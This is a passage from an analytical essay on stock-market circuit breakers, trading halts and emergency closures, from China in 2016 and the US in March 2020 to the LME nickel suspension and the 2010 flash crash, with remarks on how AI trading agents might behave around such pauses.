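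Some of the firms ran quantitative trading programs whose models did not account for halts. Nobody could add halts to the models in one afternoon, so the programs kept trading much as before. An AI trading agent that can read the exchange's rules could anticipate a halt and rush to trade before it, which those older programs could not do, so we can infer little about agents from how steadily the programs traded.

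### China's four days

China introduced its market-wide halts on 1 January 2016, after a crash in which the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, lost 45% in three months. A 5% move in the index in either direction would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would close the market for the day.

On Monday 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed at 1:27, and the index's loss reached 7% at 1:33. On Thursday the index was down 5% by 9:42 a.m. Trading resumed at 9:57, and the index was down 7% by 9:58. The market traded for about 13 minutes that day. An AI agent that needed 240 seconds per decision couldn't have completed one between Thursday's two halts. Regulators suspended the rule from the following day, saying they wanted trading to run more smoothly.

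The triggers were tight for such a volatile market. In 2015 the CSI 300 moved more than 5% from the previous close in 33 stretches of trading. The triggers were also only two percentage points apart, so when trading resumed after a 5% fall, a small further drop was enough to close the market.

Whether traders appear to have rushed to trade before the halts depends partly on how researchers measure a rush. Jian, Zhu and colleagues used second-by-second prices of index futures in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. As the index fell towards a trigger, sudden jumps in the futures price became more likely, especially downward ones, but the futures were no more likely to fall at any given moment and their ordinary volatility stayed about the same.

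A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose a price rises 0.05% in five out of ten minutes and falls 0.05% in the other five, ending where it began. If one of those falls is 1% instead, the price still falls in only five minutes, but it ends nearly 1% lower. A study that counted falls would find no magnet effect, while a study that looked for jumps would find one.

The choice of comparison also matters. Jian and colleagues also examined a period with no circuit breaker in which the index moved far enough to have triggered one. The distance to the would-be trigger made no significant difference to jumps in that period, which suggests that the rule had caused the effect. Tests that use only prices from 2015 find that the index, once it had moved 5%, had no particular tendency to continue to 7%. Because the halt didn't exist in 2015, these tests can't show whether it made traders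 hurry to trade before it took effect.

Jian and colleagues support their case by saying no major economic news arrived while the rule was in force. That claim is open to doubt because China's currency was weakening that week and a ban on share sales by large holders was due to expire on 8 January. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, also blame the halts, which they found delayed price discovery and contributed to volatility and speculative trading. They note that individual investors dominate the Chinese market. Individuals might panic more readily than AI agents but seem less likely to all react in the same second.

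In 1997 and 2016, many people suspected that the trigger that closed the market for the day had drawn prices towards it. A seller who missed her chance before 9:58 on 7 January 2016 had to wait until the next morning, which is much worse than waiting 15 minutes. The borrowers in the model by Chen and colleagues also fear being unable to sell before the market closes. In the United States today, only a 20% fall closes the market for the day, and the index hasn't fallen that far in one day since the exchanges adopted the present triggers in 2012.

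### Four halts in eight trading days

The current US rules first halted trading in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. The S&P 500 fell 7% on four days, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes. The MWCB Working Group gives the following times and falls, with each fall measured from the previous day's close.

| Date | Trading stopped | Reopening auctions began | Largest fall during the day | Fall at the close |
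|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

Prices moved differently after each halt. On 9 March they rose soon after the reopening, until the index was down only 5.5%, and then fell again. On 12 March they recovered a little and then fell further. On 16 March they reopened lower and climbed during the day, but dropped in the last 35 minutes after President Trump said the virus might not be under control until July or August. On 18 March they kept falling after the halt and then rallied strongly before the close.

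On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. The halts were never meant to hold prices up, and bad news kept arriving, so the lower closes don't mean the halts failed.

The halt on 9 March came more than four minutes late. Connault (2020), an analyst at the stock exchange IEX, calculated that live prices would have triggered it at 9:30:01. But the official index, as in August 2015, used Friday's closing price for any share that hadn't traded yet, and at 9:30:03, 169 of the index's 369 NYSE-listed companies still hadn't. An AI agent that used the official index to track its distance from the trigger would have overestimated how much time it had.

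People had to stop the futures market by hand. Before each halt, NYSE staff opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators and kept it open until all shares had resumed trading. Staff at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange learned on the call that the index had fallen 7% and stopped futures trading about a minute later. Around 4,400 futures and options contracts traded in the meantime. Human oversight worked at the level of the whole market, though with a delay.

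### What researchers found

Three studies of the March 2020 halts differ in their methods and in some of their findings. The exchanges produced the Working Group's report with advisers from large trading firms. *Circuit breakers and market quality* is a 2022 paper from the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' global industry group. The third study is a research paper by Li and Yao.

| Study | What it compared | What it found |
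|---|---|---|
| MWCB Working Group | The four days with January 2020 and with other volatile days that spring | Volatility fell after the halts, which seemed to do no harm; no magnet effect |
| *Circuit breakers and market quality* | Trading before and after each halt | Traders held back before the halts; afterwards returns steadied, selling pressure eased and trading costs fell |
| Li and Yao | Difference-in-differences using detailed trading records | Volatility and spreads rose just after reopening, but people traded more and bought more of the hardest-hit shares |

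All three studies conclude that the halts helped on balance, though Li and Yao also found that the halts made trading conditions worse at first. The other two studies come from bodies that run or use exchanges, and exchanges wrote the rules that the studies evaluate. Their data are detailed and worth considering, but these ties are a reason to check how well the data support the conclusions.

The evidence that the halts calmed the market is fairly weak. Three of the four began within six minutes of the opening, and the MWCB Working Group itself says that the first 15 minutes of the day are often the most volatile, so volatility would probably have fallen by the time trading resumed even without a halt. The same pattern could explain part of the disagreement over trading costs. Spreads might be narrower after a halt than in the minutes before it, but still wider than they would have been without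 one.

Some of the Working Group's other evidence is more convincing. The reopening auctions were smaller than normal opening auctions, but many stocks had already been through an opening auction that morning. Together, the two auctions traded about as many shares as a typical opening auction in January, so the halts didn't drive people away permanently. Every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

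On the magnet effect, the Working Group argues that the index kept falling after it reopened and settled at levels unrelated to either 7% or 13%. This argument does not address the effect, which concerns how prices approach a trigger before trading stops. On 16 March, prices reached the trigger one second into regular trading.

Only the 18 March halt followed a slow decline. The market began to fall at about 10:45 a.m. and took more than two hours to reach the 7% trigger. Shortly before the halt, the orders waiting at the best prices were about as large as in January for most types of shares, so buyers don't seem to have withdrawn. The World Federation's finding that traders held back from aggressive orders also counts against a rush to sell, and it fits the drop in volume that Dong and colleagues found. However, Chen and colleagues found heavier trading near the triggers in their futures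 test.

Buyers' behaviour after the halts was more encouraging than in 1997. Li and Yao found extra buying in the hardest-hit shares, which is roughly what Greenwald and Stein hoped a halt would achieve. However, market makers were more reluctant to supply liquidity after these halts than after single-stock pauses, according to the World Federation's press release on its paper, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*.

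### Trading screens during a halt

Traders were also busier during the halt than they had been in 1997. Connault found that new orders reached Nasdaq and NYSE Arca throughout the 15 minutes on 9 March. Orders on Nasdaq surged at 9:44:13, when the exchange first published the imbalance between buy and sell orders. Some of the activity looked human, because at times many orders disappeared together when nothing else seemed to be happening in the market, as if someone had decided to pull them. Connault wrote that "long halts are designed for humans", since computers don't need 15 minutes to run an auction. But he thought only traders could say whether the time had been useful.

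During the halt, the public price feed showed almost nothing, while the exchanges' own data feeds kept reporting new orders. A trading firm's AI agent could have used those feeds to follow the reopening price as it formed. A private customer and an agent that relied on the public feed would both have had almost no new market information for 15 minutes.

Even the detailed feeds were easy to misread. Normally, when a buyer offers more than a seller is asking, they trade at once, but during a halt both orders stay in the book. Just before one large fund reopened on 9 March, the highest buy order was at $205 and the lowest sell order was at $187, while buying and selling balanced at about $193. An AI agent that used the highest buy order to estimate the fund's value would have overestimated it by about $12.

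People handled the halts better with practice. Firms told the MWCB Working Group that differences between exchanges' rules, such as when traders could place or cancel orders, had caused some confusion at first, and that experience of a real halt had helped. Shares reopened fastest after the halt on 18 March, though they had also been trading for hours before it, which made them easier to price. Several members of an earlier industry task force had doubted that it made sense to halt trading so soon after the opening, but they changed their minds as more halts occurred. However, a market may go 20 years between halts, so its supervisors are likely to be out of practice when the next one comes.

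### Why futures restart first

Futures on the S&P 500 trade overnight, so they usually show where share prices will open. But before three of the March halts, futures had already fallen 5%, the most the futures exchange then allowed overnight. Traders could see that shares would open at least 5% lower, but not whether the fall would be 5% or 9%. When the share market halted, futures stopped too, so nobody had a live price for the whole market while preparing for thousands of reopening auctions.

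The task force asked the Chicago Mercantile Exchange to fix both problems. Since 12 October 2020, the overnight limit has been 7%, and during a 15-minute halt, futures restart five minutes before shares.

Suppose trading halts with the index at 4,650, and ten minutes later futures reopen at a price that implies 4,600, about 1.1% lower. A bidder for a share that was at $93 before the halt now has reason to think it is worth closer to $92. Without the futures price, she would have to estimate the new value from the orders for that share alone.

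The drawback is less time to decide. An AI agent that needs 240 seconds per decision can complete only two before futures restart. If many agents sell futures immediately, the falling price will also affect every share auction. The SEC staff thought something similar happened after the 1997 reopening, when a sharp drop in futures led share traders to expect another halt.

The US seems not to have had a market-wide halt since the change, so nobody knows how the change works in practice. In *Market-wide circuit breakers*, the trading firm Optiver argues that the March 2020 halts worked well, but that shares and futures should follow coordinated rules before the regular session opens as well as during it.

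### Recent halts in Asia

Japan has no rule that halts trading in all shares. When its Nikkei 225 index fell 12.4% on 5 August 2024, circuit breakers paused trading in index futures while shares kept trading within their daily price limits. South Korea halted its share market the same day. Trading was also halted on Istanbul's exchange in March 2025, after the arrest of the city's mayor, and on Pakistan's in April 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs.

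South Korea has by far the most recent experience with market-wide halts. Its exchange stops the main market for 20 minutes when the Kospi, the main share index, stays more than 8% below the previous close for a full minute, according to Oh in the news site DigitalToday. Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026) counted 11 halts up to 26 June, only six of them before 2026. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reported that the count for 2026 had reached ten by 6 November.

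The causes of South Korea's halts ranged from war in the Middle East to doubts about spending on AI, and the results varied as much as in the United States. On 4 March the market fell 12% (MoneyWeek, *Stock market circuit breaker*, 2026). On 9 March trading stopped at 10:31 a.m. with the Kospi at 5,132. At 11:02, after trading had resumed, the index was at 5,134 (IntelliNews, *South Korean stocks nosedive over 8%*, 2026), so the halt had hardly changed the price. The index then recovered to close at 5,252, down 6% (The Financial News, *KOSPI holds the 5,200 level despite circuit breaker...KOSDAQ closes at 1,100*, 2026).

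On 9 March, individual investors bought 4.6 trillion won more in shares than they sold, while foreign investors and institutions were net sellers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Reeling from 'War and Oil Price Shock'... KOSPI Closes Down 5.96%*. These totals cover the whole day, so they don't show whether the halt persuaded anyone to buy.

South Korea also has a milder measure, called a "sidecar", that stops only some automated trading. If index futures move 5% and stay there for a minute, it suspends computerised program orders in that direction for five minutes, while other orders continue. The exchange had used it nine times in 2026 by 18 March, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KOSPI Surpasses 5,900... Sidecar Triggered for Ninth Time This Year*.

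A sidecar is attractive for human oversight because it slows machines without stopping people. But on 9 March a sidecar on program selling didn't prevent a halt, which followed 85 minutes later. Sidecars also depend on the exchange being able to identify which orders to stop. Program orders typically cover many stocks at once, so an AI agent that sells one stock at a time from a customer's account might look like any other private investor.

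No study of South Korea's 2026 halts seems to have appeared yet, but they could be more informative than the US halts. They happened under one rule, for different reasons and at different times of day, from 9:03 a.m. on 6 November to 2:33 p.m. on 23 June. Researchers could compare them with days when the index fell 7% and then rose again, much as Goldstein and Kavajecz used the near miss in 1997.

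### How little a few halts can show

Market-wide halts are likely to remain rare in the United States. Between 1962 and March 2021, the S&P 500 fell at least 7% below the previous close on only 16 days, including the four days in March 2020 when trading was halted. Those four halts also weren't independent tests, because they came within eight trading days during one pandemic, and the halt on 16 March followed an emergency interest-rate cut by the Federal Reserve the evening before.

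Each of the four halts in March 2020 stopped more than 9,000 securities, so a researcher can study over 36,000 reopenings, but the sample for judging what a halt does to the market is still four. If good news about the virus arrived an hour after a halt, it would lift most of the securities together, and the researcher could easily mistake the effect of the news for an effect of the halt.

If halts had no effect and the index was equally likely to close above or below the level at which trading stopped, it would still close below that level on at least three days out of four about 31% of the time. Even if it had closed higher on all four days, the probability of that happening by chance would have been one in 16. So the closing prices can't show whether halts help or harm, and minute-by-minute studies of trading offer little basis for predicting the effects of the next halt.

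The index has not reached the higher triggers, 13% and 20%, since the present US rules took effect, though it came within one percentage point of 13% on 16 March 2020. The MWCB Working Group declined to say whether there would be a magnet effect near 20%, where the signs from 1997 and China are most worrying.

The cases provide even less evidence about markets dominated by AI trading agents. The US and Chinese halts happened before such agents were widely used. Some may have been trading in South Korea in 2026, but researchers don't know which orders came from agents, so they can't tell whether agents sold before the halts, bought during the reopenings or made any difference.

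## Evidence from nights, weekends and emergency closures

Stock exchanges close every night and weekend, so researchers have far more closures to study than market-wide halts. Share prices move much less while an exchange is closed, but less news comes out then too, so the closure itself may explain little of the difference.

### The Wednesdays of 1968

*Stock Return Variances* (French and Roll, 1986) examined the common shares on the New York and American stock exchanges from 1963 to 1982. It measured volatility by variance, which squares each price move before averaging, so a 2% move counts four times as much as a 1% move. The variance from Friday's close to Monday's was only 10.7% higher than that of a single weekday, whereas it would have been three times as large if prices moved at the same rate around the clock.

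An exchange that opens for six hours a day is closed for 18 hours between weekday sessions and 66 hours over a weekend. If c is the variance in an hour when the exchange is closed and o is the variance in an hour when it is open, then 66c + 6o = 1.107 × (18c + 6o). This gives o ≈ 72c, so the variance in an hour of trading was about 72 times the variance in an hour of the weekend.

French and Roll separated the effect of closing from the effect of quiet weekends by studying the second half of 1968, when the exchanges closed on Wednesdays because they had fallen behind with their paperwork. Companies, courts and government offices stayed open. The variance of price changes from Tuesday's close to Thursday's was only 14.5% higher than the variance for one day. It would have been about twice the one-day figure if Wednesday's news had affected prices in the normal way. In the other half-years,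 the variance over the same two days averaged exactly twice the one-day figure and was never less than 1.18 times that figure.

Public news can't explain this, because it can change a share's value whether or not the exchange is open. French and Roll considered two other explanations. One is private information, such as an analyst's conclusion that a company is worth more than its share price. It affects the price only when someone trades on it, and people have less reason to look for it when they can't trade. The other is that trading itself creates noise, for example when investors overreact to one another's trades.

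Most of the missing movement should have appeared over the following days if private information was the reason, and none should ever have appeared if the reason was noise. Over a full week that included a closed Wednesday, variance was 18% lower than in a normal week, which fits noise. But the same calculation for other half-years gave results from 46% lower to 104% higher, so the 18% figure is weak evidence.

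Pricing errors eventually get corrected, which makes a better test possible. Suppose traders overreact and push a share from $100 to $103 on Monday, then it falls to $102 on Tuesday. The squared daily moves add up to 10, but the squared two-day move is only 4. French and Roll found that variance over six months was about 88% of what the daily moves implied. Part of the gap exists because a day's last trade may be at either a buyer's or a seller's price. They estimated that mispricing caused between 4% and 12% of daily variance.

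So trading does seem to create some volatility, but French and Roll attributed most of the difference to private information. In their appendix, they roughly calculated that a closed Wednesday produced only about 16% as much information as a normal business day. Using a different method in *What moves stock prices?* (2019), Brogaard, Nguyen and colleagues attributed 31% of variance to noise and 24% to private information about companies. If the later estimate is more accurate, a closure may prevent more noise than French and Roll thought.

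A market closure is useful when it stops traders from overreacting to each other. If it mainly stops them from finding things out, prices are calmer partly because traders know less, and prices have to catch up later. AI trading agents could strengthen either effect. Agents that copied one another's trades would create more noise for a closure to interrupt. But agents can also do research overnight for very little money, so more information might build up while the market is closed and reach prices all at once when it opens.

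Opening prices can be poor even without AI agents. The Tokyo Stock Exchange held one auction after the overnight closure and another after the lunch break. *Volatility, Efficiency, and Trading* found that prices in the morning auction were noisy, while prices in the midday auction were no worse than closing prices. Since both auctions worked the same way, the length of the overnight closure probably caused the noise.

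### Trading before the close and after the open

Closures also change how people trade while the market is open. *Trading and Returns under Periodic Market Closures* (Hong and Wang, 2000) models investors who trade partly to hedge other risks and partly because some know more than others. In the model, investors can adjust their hedges at any time during the day but not overnight, so holding a hedge through a closure is riskier. They therefore cut back before the close and rebuild their positions after the open.

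For example, a thousand investors might each hold 1,000 shares as a hedge during the day but only 600 overnight. Together they would sell 400,000 shares late in the afternoon and buy them back the next morning, even if there was no news.

In Hong and Wang's model, trading is heaviest around the open and the close, and volatility is lowest in the middle of the day, as it tends to be in real markets. Prices also vary more from one opening to the next than from one close to the next, which fits the noisy morning auctions in Tokyo. Dai, Li and colleagues later reproduced this volume pattern in a model with trading costs (*Portfolio choice with market closure and implications for liquidity premia*).

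The rush before a scheduled close resembles the magnet effect, but selling can't bring the closing time forward, so the rush lacks the feedback that makes the magnet effect dangerous. People supervising AI agents also know when the rush will happen, so they can have enough staff at 3:45 p.m. every day.

### When exchanges close in an emergency

Almost every stock exchange in the world closed when the First World War began in 1914. According to Taylor's *Stock Market Closures*, officials feared that investors would overreact to the declarations of war and force losses on anyone who sold. Later emergency closures have been shorter and have often had more practical reasons.

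| Stock market | Closed | Main reason | First day after reopening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1987 | 20–23 October, four trading days | Worldwide crash, unsettled trades and fears that the futures market's guarantor would fail | Down 33% |
| New York, 2001 | 11–14 September, four trading days | Terrorist attacks near the exchange | S&P 500 down 4.9% |
| Athens, 2015 | 29 June–31 July, five weeks | Greece closed its banks and restricted withdrawals | Down 16% |
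| Moscow, 2022 | 28 February–23 March, over three weeks | Sanctions after Russia invaded Ukraine | Up 4.4% |

The Hong Kong and New York markets closed for the same number of days, but prices fell nearly seven times as far in Hong Kong when trading resumed. Athens and Moscow both closed for much longer, and prices then rose in one market and fell in the other. The length of a closure is therefore of little use in predicting how prices will move when it ends.

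The price on the first day back reflects both the closure and everything that happened during it, so a fall alone doesn't show whether the closure helped or hurt. Suppose bad news would have lowered an index by 5 points a day for four days, from 100 to 80. If the exchange closes for those four days and the index reopens at 80, the closure seems to have caused the fall, although the index would have reached 80 anyway. If panic would have taken the index to 70 without the closure, the same reopening at 80 means the closure helped.

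Researchers can compare markets that closed with markets that stayed open, but these also differ in other ways. In October 1987, Hong Kong's market closed for four days while Australia's stayed open, yet shares fell by similar amounts over the month, about 46% in Hong Kong and 42% in Australia. This makes it seem less likely that the closure caused Hong Kong's 33% fall on reopening. But Hong Kong's futures market was also close to collapse, and Australia's was not.

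Officials also choose when to reopen and under what rules. Moscow resumed trading in only 33 shares, banned short selling (betting on a fall by selling borrowed shares) and stopped foreigners from selling. The government had promised to buy shares. A price rise under those conditions is weak evidence of what investors thought Russian companies were worth.

Long suspensions of single shares also provide evidence. VoxChina's *Trading Suspensions, Liquidity, and Information Acquisition in the Chinese Stock Market* reports that suspended Chinese shares often jump up or down when they resume trading, even after adjusting for market-wide movements. This is probably because information accumulates while nobody can trade on it. But part of the jump may come from the news that prompted the suspension, as with the halts that Lee and colleagues studied.

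Closures can be useful even if they don't reduce volatility. In Hong Kong, the government and banks arranged a HK$2 billion rescue for the futures market's guarantor before trading resumed. In New York, engineers repaired telephone and data lines, firms tested their systems, and the Federal Reserve cut interest rates on the morning of the reopening.

### The night nickel doubled

The London Metal Exchange's suspension of nickel trading in March 2022 is unusually well documented because it led to an independent review, two court judgments and a fine. The fullest account of what staff knew is the *Final Notice* (2025), in which the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's markets regulator, explained the fine.

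The price of nickel for delivery in three months opened just under $30,000 a tonne on Monday 7 March and passed $50,000 by the evening. Russia, a large producer, had invaded Ukraine, and traders feared sanctions. Many firms had also sold nickel futures and were losing money as the price rose. They had to pay more margin or buy nickel to close their positions, and their buying pushed the price up further in a short squeeze.

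Senior managers discussed suspending trading or setting a price limit that Monday. One board member repeated Fama's objection in an email, writing that "as soon as you unsuspend you get the pent up volatility". The exchange's Special Committee, which could intervene in emergencies, decided to do more work before imposing a limit. That evening a board member wondered why nickel was up 66% when aluminium, another Russian export, was down 3%. A manager replied that sanctions explained only the first 10–15% and that the rest came from the squeeze.

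Nobody passed these worries on to the team in Hong Kong, usually two people, that would watch the market overnight. The exchange had price bands that rejected orders too far from recent prices. But it had trained the team to keep genuine trades flowing, and staff in London had already switched the bands off several times on Monday. The Hong Kong team had asked whether such a big move called for a circuit breaker, and staff in London had answered that the exchange didn't use them.

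| London time, 8 March | Nickel price | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 a.m. | About $50,000 | Trading opened under the Hong Kong team's supervision |
| 4:49 a.m. | $60,000 | The team switched off the price bands |
| About 5:30 a.m. | Between $60,000 and $70,000 | Matthew Chamberlain, the exchange's chief executive, woke up and saw the price |
| 6:08 a.m. | $101,365 | Senior managers had begun to discuss a suspension a minute earlier |
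| 7:30 a.m. | Just above $80,000 | Executives met and confirmed the suspension |
| 8:15 a.m. | Above $80,000 | Trading stopped |
| 12:05 p.m. | No trading | The exchange announced that it was cancelling the day's trades |

The bands had limited the rise to $6,000 an hour. Without them, the price rose more than $41,000 in 79 minutes. The Hong Kong team watching the market had no authority to suspend it, and the people who did were asleep. The team sent emails about the rising price, but, as at Knight Capital, nobody was reading them. It could have telephoned a manager but thought that switching off the bands was routine.

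According to the High Court's *Elliott Associates and Jane Street Global Trading v London Metal Exchange* (2023), Chamberlain concluded by about 5:50 a.m. that the market was disorderly, because he could find no news that explained the price. Trading continued for almost another two and a half hours. At 7:24 a colleague circulated an estimate that members would owe another $19.75 billion in margin by 9 a.m. if the exchange's clearing house used the latest prices. At least five members were likely to default.

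At 9 a.m., with trading stopped, Chamberlain and at least 24 other executives met online to decide what to do about the morning's trades. If they let the trades stand, collecting margin at the new prices risked the defaults, and calculating it from Monday's close might leave the clearing house with too little money to cover its risks. They rejected changing the prices, because traders might not have agreed to the adjusted ones. After 52 minutes Chamberlain decided to cancel every trade made since midnight.

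The High Court valued the cancelled trades at about $12 billion, and the FCA at $13.4 billion. The cancellation covered trades from early in the morning, when nickel was only about 4% above Monday's close, because nobody at the meeting could say when the market had become disorderly. Elliott, a hedge fund, said it lost $456 million in profits. Jane Street, a trading firm, said it lost $15 million.

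The stop gave the executives time to compare options, but they still lacked important facts. They did not learn until around the next day that their own staff had switched off the price bands. They also could not see large positions that firms held in private contracts outside the exchange. According to a new estimate that arrived at 9:47, just before the meeting ended, members would owe only $750 million more if the trades stood and margin was based on Monday's close. The head of the clearing house still thought some members might default.

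The exchange published an independent review by the consultancy Oliver Wyman in January 2023. The review covered only the events that led up to the suspension, so it didn't assess the decision to cancel the trades. Home (2023), a Reuters columnist, reported the review's finding that four large holders of short positions and one financial firm on the other side were at the centre of the crisis. In its *LME Group Response to Oliver Wyman Independent Review* (2023), the exchange stressed the role of private contracts.

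Elliott and Jane Street challenged that decision in court and lost. The High Court held that the exchange had the power to cancel the trades and, according to Mining Weekly's *LME triumphs in lawsuit over cancelled nickel trades* (2023), no duty to consult the two firms first. The Court of Appeal's *R (Elliott Associates) v London Metal Exchange* (2024) records that Elliott argued on appeal, among other things, that Chamberlain had irrationally failed to investigate why the price had risen or notice that the bands were switched off. The judges dismissed the appeal. City AM's *Elliott’s appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed* (2024) quotes their finding that the law required the exchange to have a power to cancel trades after extreme price moves.

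Elliott also claimed that the exchange had interfered with its property. Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* explains that the Court of Appeal accepted that Elliott's agreements were property, but held that its rights had always been subject to the exchange's power to cancel. These rulings settle whether the exchange acted lawfully, but not whether it made a good decision.

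The cancellation may have prevented a wave of failures. *Central Clearing and Trade Cancellation* (Heilbron, 2024) reports that the margin calls threatened to put 12 of the clearing house's 45 members into default and use up its default fund. But traders who had correctly judged the market bore much of the cost, and the Bank of England concluded that the disruption had undermined confidence in the nickel market. Trading restarted on 16 March with daily price limits, but the exchange did not resume nickel trading during Asian hours for a year.

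In March 2025 the FCA fined the exchange £9.2 million, its first fine of a UK investment exchange. The exchange accepted that the price had risen faster than it would have if some of its systems had worked differently, according to Markets Media's *First FCA enforcement and fine against a recognised investment exchange*. In Shanghai, an automatic circuit breaker stopped nickel futures trading on both mornings without anyone needing to be awake to trigger it.

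Subrahmanyam saw officials' unpredictability as a reason to let them decide when to halt a market, but the nickel case suggests that this unpredictability can be expensive. Suppose an AI agent sells nickel in London at $80,000 a tonne and buys the same amount elsewhere at $75,000, expecting a safe profit of $5,000 a tonne. If London cancels the sale and the price elsewhere falls to $45,000, the agent loses $30,000 a tonne. Even a supervisor who checked every trade might not have prevented the loss.

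### Rescues over a weekend

Weekends give authorities more time than a trading halt does, and nobody has to decide to stop the market. In March 2023, US and Swiss officials used two successive weekends to deal with failing banks.

Customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion on Thursday 9 March. Regulators could not wait for the weekend and closed the bank on Friday. They then had until Monday morning to stop the run from spreading. When they failed to find a buyer, they announced on Sunday evening that the government would protect all deposits, including those above the usual $250,000 limit. The Federal Reserve also offered banks loans against their bonds at face value, though many of the bonds were worth less.

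On Monday the S&P 500 fell only about 0.2%. But shares in First Republic, another bank with many large depositors, fell 62%, and single-stock pauses repeatedly interrupted trading in regional banks. The weekend had given officials time to design a rescue, but the rescue did not persuade investors that every bank was safe, and First Republic failed seven weeks later.

The Swiss central bank offered Credit Suisse emergency cash on the night of Wednesday 15 March. Credit Suisse shares rose 19% on Thursday but fell again on Friday. Over the weekend the government pushed through a sale to UBS for 3 billion Swiss francs, less than half of Credit Suisse's market value at Friday's close. Officials announced the deal on Sunday 19 March, before Asian markets opened. On Monday UBS shares rose slightly after an early fall, while Credit Suisse shares lost more than half their value.

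The closure gave officials time to act, but they had to finish before markets reopened. The Swiss government used emergency powers to skip a shareholder vote, and the regulator wiped out about 16 billion francs of the bank's bonds. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the regulator had no legal basis for wiping out the bonds, and the regulator appealed. As with the nickel trades, a decision that people made within hours led to years of legal dispute.

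On both weekends, bank branches and the main US systems for large payments were closed, as well as the stock exchanges. If customers' AI agents had been able to move money out of other banks on Saturday, closed share markets alone would have given US officials much less protection. A crisis as fast as the ones Danielsson and Uthemann predict could also start on a Tuesday morning and end long before the weekend.

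Markets moved very differently after weekends at the start of the Covid-19 crisis. The MWCB Working Group's timeline records bad news over the weekend of 22–23 February 2020 and a 3.4% fall in the S&P 500 on Monday. The next weekend, central banks said they would support markets, and the index rose 4.6%. More bad news over the weekend of 7–8 March and a collapse in oil prices on Sunday evening led to a market-wide halt on Monday.

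On Sunday 15 March the Federal Reserve cut interest rates by a percentage point, to nearly zero, but shares still fell far enough to trigger a trading halt one second into Monday's session. Perhaps investors took the cut as a sign that the economy was in worse trouble than they had thought. Shares might also have fallen even further without the cut, because more of the US economy had shut down that weekend.

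On Tuesday 17 March, the Federal Reserve announced a lending programme for short-term debt markets, and the Trump administration backed direct payments to individuals. The S&P 500 rose 6% that day, before investors had a weekend to consider the news. On Wednesday, the index fell far enough to trigger another trading halt.

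## What people do with the time a pause gives

Officials used the closures in New York and Hong Kong to repair telephone lines and arrange a rescue. A pause of minutes or seconds leaves much less time for such work. The most famous short pause lasted five seconds, which gave traders and supervisors little time to think, even though time to think is the usual argument for short pauses.

### Five seconds in the flash crash

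On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a large mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints a summary of the official report on what followed, by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

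Volume was a bad guide to how much the market could absorb, because high-frequency firms bought contracts from the program and then traded them back and forth among themselves. If 50,000 contracts change hands in a minute, such a program sells 4,500 in the next. If fast traders resell each contract once, volume doubles and the program sells 9,000, even though nobody new wants to own any. In one 15-second stretch, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. The program finished in 20 minutes. The fund group had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts in an earlier sale, which it carried out partly by hand and partly with programs that considered price.

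Buyers were meanwhile disappearing, according to a speech by Gregg Berman, an SEC official who worked on the investigation (Berman 2010, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*). Waiting buy orders fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40 p.m. and about 1,000 a few minutes later. But the orders closest to the current price held steady for most of the afternoon, and the spread stayed narrow even as prices fell, so anyone who judged the market by its spread would have seen little wrong.

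At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, after the price had dropped more than 5% in under five minutes. During the pause, some of the selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. In its *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010), CME Group, which owns the exchange, credits the pause with letting traders enter, change or cancel orders.

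In five seconds, a person at a screen might cancel one order but could hardly find out who was selling or why. Nobody stopped the fund group's program. It sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 afterwards, and was still selling as the market recovered. It finished at about 2:51, while prices were rising quickly.

The pause probably didn't slow the program much, since five seconds without trading is a twelfth of the minute over which it measured volume. More likely, it stopped fast traders from passing contracts around and let buy orders build up. Suppose buyers send orders for 300 contracts a second and sellers normally fill them immediately, so none build up. A five-second pause would let orders for 1,500 contracts accumulate, more than the roughly 1,050 that remained when the real pause began. This helps only if some sellers hold back during the pause, as they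 apparently did.

None of that required deliberation, and most of the benefit went to programs that could react within five seconds. A slow AI trading agent would have missed the pause just as a person would. This is also a single case with nothing to compare it to, so buyers might have returned at about the same time without the pause. Members of an official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well that day but might be too short after a big news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. That seems right, because orders can build up in seconds while people need longer to digest news.

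### The quarter of an hour that followed

People played a larger part in the second half of the crash, when individual shares collapsed after the futures had started to recover. Many firms' trading systems had stopped automatically because prices had moved beyond the firms' preset limits. The firms had designed these private pauses to let traders and risk managers assess the market before resuming, which is much how defenders of circuit breakers hope people will use a halt.

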